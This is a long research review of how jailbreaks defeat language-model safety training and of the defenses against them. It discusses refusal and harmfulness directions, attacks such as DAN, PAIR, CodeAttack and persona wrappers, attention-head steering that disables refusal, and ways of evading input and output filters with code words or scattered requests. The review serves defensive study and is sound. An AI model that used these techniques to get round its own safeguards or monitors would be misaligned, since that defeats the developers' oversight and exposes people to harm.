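| Erase-and-Check | Deletes text from the end and screens what is left | 13.16% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Hides random tokens and has the model fill them in | 10.66% |
| Semantic Smoothing | Rewords the prompt and takes a majority vote | 16.00% |
| Perplexity filtering | Looks for improbable text | 11.53% |

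No defense made much difference on average. The perplexity detector never flagged an attack, because the prompts were ordinary English. Erase-and-Check let through the same share of attacks whether it deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. The old sailor's scene also has no suffix to delete, and a few typos don't stop the model from understanding the story. Rewording these prompts keeps their meaning, which is what makes the attacks work.

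The audit has weaknesses. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defense, so the average depends almost entirely on Phi-4, which complied with 24, and Granite 4.1, which complied with 56. Self-Denoised Smoothing halved the success rate on Granite to 28% but raised it on Phi-4 to 36%. SmoothLLM raised the rate on Phi-4 to 38%, which Pratap and colleagues call statistically significant (p ≈ 0.03), but one or two such results would be expected by chance among 30 pairs of models and defenses. They also ran no optimized suffixes on these models, so the contrast with fluent jailbreaks depends on earlier results from other models. They defined fluent jailbreaks partly by the lack of a removable part, so the finding that deletion fails against them is less informative than it seems.

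The sixth defense, a monitor that checks a conversation after each turn, was tested against attacks that spread a harmful goal over four innocent-looking messages. DeepSeek-R1 had refused every single-message attack, but it complied in 75.7% of these conversations. Broomfield and colleagues kept the words the same and found a difference of only about three points between one turn and several. The models and requests also differed, but the comparison suggests that innocent-looking questions help the attacker more than extra turns do.

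Zhang and colleagues raised refusals of harmful requests by adding one alarming word, so a well-chosen word may sometimes stop a fluent jailbreak that random typos can't. Still, the results on tense, grammar and structure mostly point to gaps in what safety training covers, because whole forms of request work without a search for special wording. The first rewrites in intent laundering probably point to the same gaps, although the invented setting makes them harder to interpret, and the later rewrites add a search. Optimized suffixes look much more like fragile worst-case inputs, since finding them takes a search and random edits usually break them.

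In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests on GPT-4o, suffixes optimized on Vicuna worked on only 1% of the requests, while past-tense rewording worked on 65% according to the same judge. An attacker who optimized suffixes against GPT-4o itself might well find better ones, so the 1% doesn't show that GPT-4o is robust. They also tested R2D2, a model adversarially trained against GCG, which searches for such suffixes. Past-tense rewording raised the success rate on R2D2 from 23% to 98%, so this training had given it almost no protection against a change of tense.

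## Whether the model recognizes the harm in prompts that jailbreak it

When a model refuses the old sailor's scene, it has registered that the scene contains a forbidden request, formed a refusal, and kept to that refusal while writing its answer. A jailbreak can make any of these steps fail. The attack success rate doesn't show which step failed, but the model's hidden states can help to identify it. The model needs better recognition if it never registers the scene as harmful, but better recognition won't help if it registers the harm and answers anyway.

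### A single direction for refusal

Early work looked for one direction only. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues computed a direction from harmful and harmless instructions, using the hidden states at a token just after the instruction. They then removed this direction while the model ran. If r is the direction, scaled to length 1, and h is a hidden state, removal gives

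h′ = h − (h · r) r

If r = (1, 0) and h = (3, 2), then h · r = 3 and h′ = (0, 2), so the state loses its component along r and keeps the rest. According to Chua and colleagues, removing the direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

This is strong evidence that the direction affects refusal, but with plain instructions like these, it might also track harm. *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger*, an online post, computes a similar direction in nine models and argues that the direction may track how typical an instruction looks.

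### Harm and refusal at different tokens

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates harm from refusal using the model's hidden states at two tokens. One is the last token of the user's request. The other is the last of the few tokens that the chat software adds after the request to mark the end of the user's turn. The hidden states at both can reflect the whole request. But Zhao and colleagues noticed that models refused harmful requests much less often without the added tokens, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens, after the model has read the request.

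They then collected plain requests that models had handled wrongly, either by answering a harmful one or by refusing a harmless one. At the last token of the request, the harmful requests that a model had answered lay closer to other harmful requests, and the harmless ones it had refused lay closer to other harmless requests. At the last added token, the requests were instead grouped by whether the model went on to answer or refuse them.

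Zhao and colleagues point out that the second grouping could still reflect harmfulness if the model had misclassified those requests by the last token. They therefore computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second, and tested both with a "reply-inversion task". After each request, they asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. A harmful request normally leads to a refusal, but here it should lead to the agreeable answer, "Certainly". For a request about making a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

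The harmfulness half of this test is more convincing, because a direction that only made the model refuse wouldn't make it answer "Certainly". The refusal half is weaker because "No" is the correct answer for a cake, but a push toward refusal would also produce that kind of word. In a second example from Zhao and colleagues, about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction also led the model to answer "No", which is wrong. They conclude that the direction triggers refusal words directly. That seems right, but answering "No" in both cases doesn't show how the model judges the harm. In the comments on an online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a co-author added that the model sometimes ignored the question and declined. Better evidence that the directions differ is their cosine similarity in Llama 2, which is only about 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction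 and 0 would mean right angles.

Zhao and colleagues then measured jailbreak prompts on both scales. The refusal signal was generally low, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some kinds of jailbreak. They built a detector that flags a prompt when the model's hidden state is closer to the harmful group than to the harmless one. They report that it caught 75% of the persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3, Meta's separate model for screening prompts, caught 17.8%. Qwen2 had therefore answered many requests even though its own hidden states were closer to the harmful group.

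Models also seem to recognize harmful requests even when they don't refuse them. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, and the harmfulness signal barely changed. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found directions that separated harmful from harmless requests in 12 small models, with a mean AUROC of 0.982. Some were base models without instruction tuning, and others had their refusal behavior removed. If models can already distinguish most harmful requests from harmless ones after pretraining, safety training mainly connects that ability to refusal, and a jailbreak may only need to break the connection.

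### Personas, rewordings and code

Which link breaks may depend on the wrapper. Chua and colleagues computed both directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and compared successful examples of three attacks. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, measured before the model writes anything:

| Attack | Wrapper | Harmfulness | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | A persona that ignores the rules | High | Low |
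| PAIR | A rewording found by a second model | Below zero | High |
| CodeAttack | A programming task | Near zero | Near zero |

In the paper-boat example, the model would recognize a forbidden question behind the persona but not refuse it. In the code format, it would recognize only a programming exercise.

PAIR was unusual in that the model complied even though the refusal direction was active at the end of the prompt, so an active refusal direction there doesn't guarantee a refusal. PAIR's search may often stop at a wording that barely works. Its rewordings had a negative harmfulness score, meaning they looked even less harmful than ordinary harmless prompts. Chua and colleagues think this is because PAIR makes requests sound educational or safety-minded.

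The three patterns are also less distinct on the second model, Qwen 2.5 7B. DAN and PAIR both scored moderate to high on both directions in one analysis of that model, but PAIR's harmfulness score was still below zero when averaged across layers. Only CodeAttack looked harmless on both models in every analysis. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, which uses alarming vocabulary, and the harmless ones came from ordinary chats, so PAIR's low scores may partly reflect its milder wording, the confound described earlier.

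Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, controlled for wording better. They had ChatGPT turn each harmful question into a harmless one while keeping most of the words and the sentence structure, and computed the harmfulness direction from these pairs. They tested 26 kinds of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests. In most of their models, successful jailbreaks clearly lowered the measured harmfulness at the end of the request, compared with the same requests without a jailbreak. The end of the request may also encode the decision to refuse, so they repeated the analysis with an average over all the request's tokens. The drop remained, but it was smaller in every model except MPT 7B.

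The jailbreaks that hid harm best did not work most often, which is evidence against hiding harm being the main way jailbreaks work. Asking for the answer as a poem lowered harmfulness more than almost any other jailbreak, but it worked on only 33% of requests with Vicuna 13B. On Qwen1.5 14B, a persona called the "evil confidant" lowered harmfulness much less but worked on 96% of requests. Ball and colleagues conclude that lowering harmfulness is a central mechanism in most models but not the only one.

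### Recognition during the answer

A model keeps computing hidden states as it writes, so Chua and colleagues also looked at the first 32 tokens of each answer. They found new directions for this by comparing harmful answers, which they obtained by removing the refusal direction, with ordinary answers and with refusals.

Answers to DAN and PAIR prompts now scored about as high on harmfulness as other harmful answers. Answers to CodeAttack prompts scored lower, but still differed from harmless ones. The refusal signal also rose for DAN and PAIR, but the model kept complying. Chua and colleagues say the signal came too late to stop it, which agrees with the earlier finding that once a model begins to comply, it usually continues.

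They describe this as the model recognizing harmful content as it produces it. A more modest reading is that the hidden states reflect the text the model has just written. Once an answer describes three folds of a paper boat, the model's hidden states will probably resemble those from other answers about folding boats, whatever led the model to write it. Even so, a developer could use a monitor that reads hidden states during the answer to catch attacks whose prompts look harmless.

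### Training harmfulness and refusal together

Chua and colleagues used these findings to design a training method, HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling. Let p_harm be the cosine similarity between a prompt's hidden state and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the same for refusal. For harmful prompts, the loss is

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is the level that both should reach. For harmless prompts, it is

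max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

Suppose m is 0.5 and a persona prompt has a p_harm of 0.6 and a p_ref of −0.1. The first term is 0 and the second is 0.6, so training leaves p_harm as it is and raises p_ref. A harmless prompt with the same values would have a loss of 0.6 from the first term, and training would lower its p_harm. The method also applies this loss to the start of the answer. Two more terms train the model to refuse harmful prompts and to keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's.

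The loss formula does not make refusal depend on harmfulness, so a model could reduce the loss by raising each separately on the training prompts. The hope is that a model trained to raise both together will also do so on a new prompt that would otherwise activate only one. In the layers that Chua and colleagues trained, the two directions became more similar.

HARC lowered the average attack success rate 4.67-fold on Llama and 4.75-fold on Qwen:

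| Attack | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 47.0% | 6.0% | 74.8% | 14.0% |
| Persuasion | 65.5% | 1.0% | 72.8% | 4.0% |
| DeepInception (nested stories) | 24.5% | 1.0% | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| CodeAttack | 35.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 34.0% |
| Average | 43.0% | 9.2% | 63.2% | 13.3% |

The coupling loss accounts for only part of the drop. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, with refusals as the target answers, already lowered the average attack success rates to 15.7% and 25.7%. The coupling loss helped more by reducing refusals of harmless requests. On a test of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, Llama refused 23.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.5% after HARC. DPO lowered Llama's average attack success rate to 6.7%, below HARC's, but the model then refused 48.8% of those harmless prompts. The results table omits DAN, the attack that best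 illustrates the missing link between harm and refusal, so it gives no success rate for that attack before or after training.

Resistance to CodeAttack barely improved. Chua and colleagues explain this by saying that its hidden states have almost no component along either direction, so the loss has almost nothing to amplify. The formula makes this doubtful, because a cosine changes fastest when two vectors are at right angles. A simpler explanation is that training on other harmful requests carried over to prompts that already looked somewhat harmful, but not to prompts that looked like programming. Ordinary fine-tuning raised CodeAttack's success rate on Llama from 35.0% to 45.5%. Adding DPO to HARC cut it to 6.0%, so the weakness can be reduced, but the model also refused more harmless requests. On Qwen, the same combination raised the average attack success rate from 13.3% to 26.0%.

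These tests did not include attacks adapted to HARC, and Chua and colleagues note that an attacker who knows the method might target the coupled directions. Someone with the weights can also undo the training by fine-tuning the model on about 160 harmful examples.

### A harmfulness score that ranks successful attacks last

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, asked whether a harmfulness score can predict which jailbreaks will succeed. They tested 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each both plain and in a wrapper. With Llama 3.1 8B, wrapping raised the share of harmful requests that produced harmful answers from 5% to 27%.

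They based their score on attention instead of a direction like the ones above. They inserted three learned vectors at a fixed place before the user's text, measured the attention from the end of the prompt to them, and trained a classifier on these measurements to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Because the place is fixed, a wrapper can't change where the measurement happens. The score separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.936 when the requests were plain and 0.803 when they were in wrappers.

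They then compared the 27 wrapped harmful requests that succeeded with the 73 that failed. The AUROC was 0.220, so the successful attacks mostly had lower harmfulness scores than the failed ones. A filter built on the score would therefore mostly block attacks that fail anyway. With a cutoff that flagged about 5.7% of harmless prompts, it blocked 42.5% of the failed attacks but only 14.8% (4 of 27) of the successful ones.

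The reversal makes sense if the model is more likely to refuse prompts that look more harmful. The attacks that succeed will then tend to be the ones that look least harmful, and a good harmfulness score will rank them last. A score unrelated to refusal would give an AUROC of about 0.5. The ranking was also reversed among the plain harmful requests, with an AUROC of 0.128, though only five of those succeeded. So the result suggests that a jailbreak's success still depends a great deal on whether the model recognizes the harm. Luo and colleagues hypothesize that a wrapper weakens the features behind the harmfulness score and separately changes whatever controls compliance.

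These findings can be consistent with the others because each compares successful jailbreaks with a different group of prompts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harmless prompts score 1 for harmfulness and plain harmful requests score 6, while wrapped requests score 5 when the model refuses and 4 when it answers. Ball and colleagues would find that wrapping lowers the harmfulness score (4 is less than 6), Zhao and colleagues that the model still recognizes the harm (4 is closer to 6 than to 1), and Luo and colleagues that successful attacks score below failed ones (4 is less than 5). This pattern doesn't fit every attack. In Llama, successful PAIR prompts scored below harmless ones and CodeAttack prompts scored about the same as harmless ones, so recognition at the end of the prompt seems to have failed completely in those cases.

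Luo and colleagues trained a second classifier on the same measurements to predict whether the attack would succeed. It reached an AUROC of 0.930 on wrapped requests not seen in training. Inverting the harmfulness score would give 0.780, so the model's internal state contains information about the outcome that the harmfulness score misses. Some of that information may reflect a refusal the model is starting to form. Some probably reflects the kind of wrapper, since some kinds worked far more often than others, but a baseline using each wrapper's success rate scored 0.156 lower than the classifier.

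There were only 27 successes, and a second judge accepted only 14 of them. The harmfulness score had an AUROC of 0.220 with either judge's labels, while the outcome classifier's AUROC fell to 0.883 with the second judge's labels. The reversal also appeared with Qwen as the target but not with Mistral, which answered 68% of the harmful requests without a wrapper, so wrappers had little room to increase compliance.

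### Whether different jailbreaks work in the same way

Luo and colleagues' detector for successful jailbreaks did fairly well on kinds of wrapper it hadn't seen, with an AUROC of 0.875 when they held out one kind at a time. On a separate collection of more natural jailbreaks, its AUROC was 0.725, not far above the 0.651 of a simple model that looked only at the words.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested a wider range of attacks and found much less carryover between methods. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 methods and trained probes to predict whether an attempt would succeed, using the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt. On new prompts from methods seen in training, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three of the five models and at least 70% for the other two. On a method held out of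 training, accuracy was usually lower and often fell below chance. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt.

Their result also has a less interesting explanation. A probe could do well by identifying the jailbreak method and learning how often it works, but that wouldn't help with a method missing from its training data. Success rates varied widely between methods. On Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, the typical method worked on 10% of requests and the best on more than 60%. The wrappers that Luo and colleagues held out were probably more similar to the ones they trained on.

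Ball and colleagues found signs that different kinds of jailbreak share a mechanism. For each kind, they subtracted a model's average hidden state on plain requests from its average on the same requests wrapped in the jailbreak. These jailbreak vectors pointed in similar directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66 depending on the model. They then took jailbreaks that had worked and subtracted one of these vectors from the hidden states while the model ran. On Vicuna 13B, each vector cut the success rate from 100% to 13% or less across the various kinds of jailbreak, and the vector from GCG's gibberish suffixes cut it to zero. A random vector of the same size left the success rate at 66%.

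This suggests that optimized suffixes and readable wrappers have similar effects inside a model, although from outside the suffixes look like a failure of robustness and the wrappers like a failure of coverage. But the fact that the same remedy works on both doesn't prove they have the same cause. Subtracting a jailbreak vector may simply push the model toward refusing, which would stop a jailbreak however it works. To see how much of the effect came from harmfulness, Ball and colleagues removed the harmfulness component from the vectors and repeated the subtraction. The jailbreaks' average success rate rose from 2% to 48% on Vicuna 13B, but only from 5% to 7% on MPT 7B, so harmfulness seems to have mattered little in MPT.

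Jailbreaks also carry over between models. Angell and colleagues measured how similar two models are by listing the 100 nearest neighbors of each harmless prompt in each model's hidden states. The similarity is the number of prompt-neighbor pairs that appear in both models' lists divided by the number that appear in either. If the two lists for a prompt share 50 neighbors, the overlap for that prompt is 50/150, or about 0.33. The measure depends only on which prompts are close together in each model's hidden states, not on the scale or orientation of those states.

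Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, pairs that were more similar on harmless prompts fairly consistently shared more weaknesses. One explanation is that the text wrapped around a harmful request makes a model represent it like a harmless prompt, and models with similar representations make the same mistake. The models could also recognize the harm but share a weak link between recognition and refusal. Similarity on harmless prompts doesn't show which of these two steps failed.

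### What the measurements may be picking up

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, measured how much each attention head adds to the refusal direction. Each layer of the model contains many attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. From about 10,000 attack attempts, the researchers kept those where the model had refused the plain request and answered the wrapped one, 378 for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3.

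About 20 attention heads in each model, mostly in the first few layers, supported refusal on plain harmful requests but did so much less under attack. A similar number, mostly in the middle layers, became more active under attack. To test the first group, the researchers pushed some of its heads away from refusal while the model read plain harmful requests. Changing eight heads made Llama 3 comply with 95% of the requests, compared with 4% when 21 random heads were changed. An attack can therefore defeat refusal by disturbing a very small part of the model, though real attacks may also work in other ways.

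Yin and colleagues conclude from the second group of heads that the model still represents the harm during a jailbreak, but the evidence for this is weaker. They measured activity along a refusal direction like the one Arditi and colleagues used, which doesn't separate harm from refusal. Most of the extra activity also came from the words of the wrapper, and little from the harmful request inside it, so these heads may be reacting to signs of a jailbreak. Comparing these prompts with harmless requests in the same wrappers would help settle this, but the analysis used only ordinary instructions as its harmless prompts.

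Luo and colleagues show that such a comparison can mislead. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, in Base64 or a simple letter cipher, their score still separated these from the harmless prompts, with AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.89. When they encoded both groups, the AUROC fell to about 0.5, because the score had been detecting the encoding. A role-play or a block of code can distort a direction in the same way, because it also changes the structure of the prompt.

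Most of these experiments used open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, but Chua and colleagues also applied HARC to models of about 70 billion, where it cut CodeAttack's success rate on Llama from 68.8% to 24.2%. None of the studies examined the internals of the leading commercial models, because outside researchers don't have the weights. Those models may recognize more disguised harmful requests, or refuse more reliably when they recognize the harm.

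### Recognition without refusal

If it holds up, the persona result on Llama shows a third kind of failure, in which the model recognizes the harm but doesn't refuse. Under the internal version of the coverage explanation, the model complies because it doesn't recognize the harm, but here it does. Under the robustness explanation, an attacker has to search for an unusual input, but DAN is a readable prompt that people share and reuse. Competing objectives are one possible reason the model doesn't refuse, since the instruction to stay in character may outweigh the harm it recognizes. A search like GCG's can also produce this failure, because it doesn't account for whether the model still internally represents the request as harmful.

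When a model recognizes a prompt as harmful but doesn't refuse it, teaching it to recognize more kinds of harm helps little. HARC tries to repair the link between recognition and refusal during training. A detector like the one Zhao and colleagues built doesn't depend on that link, because it can block a prompt that registers as harmful even if the model would have complied. Neither approach helps much with a request in a code format that looks harmless throughout. The 23 successful attacks that passed Luo and colleagues' filter suggest that many jailbreaks fall somewhere between these two cases.

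More varied safety data may also help when the model already recognizes the harm. In Klerings and colleagues' grammar experiment, training on mixed forms closed most of the gaps in refusal, although a probe could already detect the harm in every form. The model seems to have learned from the extra examples when to refuse, rather than what is harmful. So if wider training makes a model refuse a new kind of jailbreak, that alone doesn't show that the model previously failed to recognize the harm.

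## Training on a wider range of harmful requests and attacks

If jailbreaks work because safety training covers too few kinds of request, developers should be able to stop them by covering more. Researchers have tried this using jailbreaks from real users, machine-written variants of new attacks, training that teaches a model to answer a request wrapped in a jailbreak as it would answer the plain request, and separate filters. Each method lowered attack success rates in its own tests. Those results support the coverage explanation only if the test attacks differed enough from the ones in training.

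Only attacks from a new family test the coverage explanation, because both explanations predict some protection against close copies of the training attacks. If a model has trained on the old sailor's scene, for example, a scene in which a pirate teaches a parrot has new wording but belongs to the same attack family, while a request encoded in Base64 belongs to a different one.

### Jailbreaks from real users

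Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, looked for jailbreaks in two public collections of conversations between people and chatbots. They kept about 16,850 prompts that a moderation filter had flagged and that drew harmful answers from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these and identified 35 tactics, such as role-play or supplying the first words of the answer. They then used GPT-4 to search the rest for these tactics and new ones. After merging duplicates, they had about 5,700 tactics, and the average prompt combined six.

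They then had a language model rewrite plain harmful requests using two to seven of these tactics at a time. The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 pairs of prompts and answers. It contains plain harmful requests, jailbreak versions of them, plain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and harmless requests that look like jailbreaks. In the paper-boat example, the last kind might be a request for a scene where the old sailor teaches a child to tie a knot.

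To find out what each kind contributes, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on general data plus different parts of WildJailbreak. The first three columns of results are attack success rates, and the last is the share of harmless look-alikes that the model refused:

| Safety data added | Plain requests (HarmBench) | DAN personas | New WildJailbreak attacks | Look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
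| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain requests, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreaks and harmless look-alikes | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Harmful requests only, plain and jailbreak | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

Training on plain requests nearly eliminated harmful answers to them, but more than half of the jailbreaks still worked. After training only on jailbreaks and look-alikes, a fifth of the plain requests still worked, even though the harm in them was undisguised. The model learned to refuse harmful requests mainly in the forms it had seen, as expected if jailbreaks result from a gap in what safety training covers.

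Without the harmless examples in training, the model refused 54.4% of the look-alikes, so it had partly learned to refuse a style. DAN attacks also succeeded against this model 36.7% of the time, compared with 14.0% for the model trained on the full mix. The look-alikes probably explain the difference. They make style useless as a clue, so the model has to learn something about the request itself, which still helps when the style changes. The amount of data is a less likely explanation, because the model trained on jailbreaks and look-alikes also got two of the four kinds of data, and DAN succeeded against it only 16.0% of the time.

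Neither set of test jailbreaks introduced a new family of attacks. The new WildJailbreak attacks came from the same process as the training attacks and differed only in wording. Other researchers had collected the DAN prompts, but those prompts rely on personas, and role-play was already among the mined tactics.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how much safety data a model needs. Their score averaged the share of harmful requests that failed and the share of harmless requests that the model answered. Adding 2,000 safety examples raised the score considerably, but reaching about 95% took up to 60,000 mixed with 150,000 general examples, which is more than a quarter of the mix. Bianchi and colleagues found that a safety share of about 5% was often enough for plain toxic prompts. The models and tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but covering disguised requests seems to take much more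 data than covering plain ones.

Training on the full mix added few needless refusals. The model refused 1.6% of the look-alikes. On a separate set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, it refused 8.8%, compared with 8.4% for the model trained without safety data.

### Variants of newly observed attacks

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) started from robustness researchers' experience that attackers soon break new defenses. They proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and quickly train against each one, instead of trying to build a model that resists every attack. This training addresses a gap in coverage, because it is meant to block a whole class of attacks from one or a few examples.

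In this method, a language model first reads an observed jailbreak, summarizes its strategy and writes variants for other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts per strategy. The developer then fine-tunes a guard model on the variants and an equal number of harmless prompts. The guard model is separate from the main model and screens prompts before the main model answers. Peng and colleagues tested this on three main models with six jailbreak strategies, including PAIR, ciphers and conversations that escalate gradually.

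After the guard was given one example of each strategy, the attack success rate fell more than 240-fold on new requests that used the same strategies. It fell more than 15-fold on altered versions of those strategies. For example, a guard trained on two simple encodings was tested on Morse code, and one trained on requests hidden in code or tables was tested on requests hidden in a paragraph.

The average success rate over both sets of attacks fell from 12% without generated variants to about 1.3% with the full set. Peng and colleagues kept the training sets the same size by repeating examples when they had fewer variants, so the improvement came from the variety of the examples rather than their number. This is good evidence that varied examples help a guard generalize within a family of attacks.

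This test provides little evidence about new families of attacks. Morse code differs from the other encodings, but it is still an encoding. The guard had also been trained on all six strategies together, so some shifted attacks only combined techniques that had appeared separately in its training, such as gradual conversation and encoding. Testing new families would mean training the guard on five strategies and evaluating it on the sixth.

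Peng and colleagues set the guard's cutoff to keep its refusal rate on the training prompts unchanged. On WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly. This result makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the harmless training prompts also came from WildChat, and the original guard had probably never been trained on that data.

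The approach also requires someone to notice the first successful attacks. Peng and colleagues point out that the approach suits harms that need many exchanges with a jailbroken model, because the developer then has time to respond. If one answer can cause serious damage, the developer may respond too late.

### Answering a wrapped request like the plain one

Consistency training uses the model's own behavior as the training target. The model already refuses the plain question about paper boats, so the developer trains it to respond the same way when the question appears inside the sailor's scene. Nobody has to write a refusal or decide what makes the scene suspicious.

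In the older version, a frozen copy of the model answers the plain request once, and the model in training learns to imitate that fixed answer when it sees the wrapped request. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that models trained this way tend to memorize the surface of the training examples. In their version, the model in training, π, writes its own answer y to the wrapped request x′. The frozen copy, π₀, sees only the plain request x and scores each token of that answer:

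δₜ = log π(yₜ | x′, earlier tokens of y) − log π₀(yₜ | x, earlier tokens of y)

Training lowers the average of δ. Suppose that after reading the sailor's scene, the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8 as the first token, while the frozen copy, which sees the plain question, gives it 0.01. Then δ is log(0.8/0.01), or about 4.4, and training makes "Sure" less probable. If the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.1 and the copy gives it 0.9, δ is about −2.2, and training makes "Sorry" more probable. Because the model writes a new answer at every training step, training corrects the mistakes it currently makes.

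Han and colleagues trained on only 100 harmful requests and tested on another 100, each in a PAIR wrapper. Training reduced the success rate of the test jailbreaks on three open models from 32%, 38% and 36% to 0%, 0% and 1%. The older version did about as well, with rates of 0%, 4% and 0%. With only 100 test prompts, a measured rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of almost 4%.

The on-policy version did better than the older version against an attacker model trained separately against each defended model. The attacker succeeded on at most 1.2% of requests against the on-policy version. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the older version. On the smallest model, for example, the success rate is about 12% in the main text and 16.9% in the appendix.

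The test requests and their wording were new, but the attacks were the same type as in training. Every wrapper in training and in the fixed test was a role-play or an invented scenario, and the attacker model learned from examples of the same kind. These results therefore don't show whether a model trained on such wrappers would resist harmful requests written in cipher or framed as a programming task.

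It is also unclear how much the training reduces the models' usefulness. Han and colleagues give no refusal rates for harmless stories, and all 100 training requests were harmful, so the models may have learned to refuse role-play in general. The losses they measured in other abilities were larger than the paper's title suggests. Qwen3 8B's accuracy fell from 57.1% to 37.9% on graduate-level science questions and from 80.8% to 59.2% on math problems. The older version reduced gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on the math problems from 90.6% to 6.8%. Its perfect record against jailbreaks on that model is therefore less impressive, because a model that can barely answer anything will also give few useful harmful answers.

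### Filters trained from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that they made an early attempt to fine-tune a model on attacks that had succeeded against it, but the training did not carry over reliably, for example from ordinary text to code. The group, most of them at Anthropic, therefore trained separate filters to screen the model's inputs and outputs instead of changing the model itself.

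Developers begin with a constitution, a list of permitted and restricted topics in ordinary language. For paper boats, the list might restrict folding instructions but permit the history of sailing. A model without safety training writes requests and answers on each topic. Other programs then translate them, reword them or put them into known jailbreaks, sometimes applying several of these changes in a row, and a language model writes further attacks. One filter learns from these examples to classify prompts. A second reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it at any token. To restrict a new topic, developers edit the list and generate new data.

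The group tested a prototype by red-teaming, in which people try to break a system so that its developer can find the weaknesses. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, and together they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. No reported jailbreak got the prototype to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But the prototype was unusable because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service.

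A later version covered only chemical weapons and had a longer list of permitted topics. In an automated test, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%, while refusing an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic. Covering more kinds of harm led to more refusals. Applying the improved method to the prototype's wider range of topics brought the refusal rate to about 1.74%.

For some of their test attacks, the group built a held-out set of 5,681 attempts from techniques and transformations they had not used to vary the training data, including some entirely new jailbreaks. This set comes closer to testing new families of attacks than anything in the three methods above. But they don't break down the results by family, and a new transformation may still resemble an old one. They also used their jailbreak dataset to choose the filters' cutoffs, which probably made the results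 look somewhat better than they would on unseen attacks.

The most successful red-teamers mostly reworded requests to sound innocent or elicited very long answers that earned points from the automated grader. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were less useful than their scores suggest. Intent laundering also relies mainly on innocent rewording, so even broad training did not fully cover this kind of attack.

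### Judging the whole exchange

Further testing exposed weaknesses in filters that check prompts and answers separately. Attackers could scatter a request in harmless-looking pieces across a long prompt, or have the model use code words in its answer. For example, if the model writes "season the soup" to mean "fold the paper", a filter that checks only the answer will classify it as a recipe.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two filters with one that reads the answer together with the prompt. The filter can recognize code words more easily when it also reads the instruction that introduced them. To save computation, the final system first uses a probe on the model's hidden states. The probe reads every layer at every token but adds almost no computation, because the model has already produced those states. It sends about 5.5% of exchanges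 to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more attacks than either alone.

Over a month of real traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of requests. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 0.38% from 2025, because the traffic and the versions were different. Cunningham and colleagues' own copy of the earlier design refused 0.073%, and an intermediate version without the probe refused only 0.036%. The final system's clearest gain was that it used only about 3.5% as much computation as the earlier design.

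Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts to jailbreak the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours, with rewards of up to $35,000. No attack got the system to answer all eight target questions with even half the detail of an undefended model. One attack, after 30 hours of work, got it to answer more than five at that level.

One successful attack is too few to rank the systems confidently. The earlier design had 13 such successful attacks in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Experts from outside the reward program also found universal jailbreaks for the intermediate version, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

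The red-teamers were free to invent new families of attack, which makes this a harder test than any fixed list. But Cunningham and colleagues didn't separate the attacks that resembled the training data from those that didn't, so it isn't a clean test of new families. The result shows that broad training, a narrow range of topics and several layers of defense can together make successful attacks laborious for people to find. Because the study didn't compare filters trained on narrow and broad data, we can't tell how much of that effect comes from the breadth of the training.

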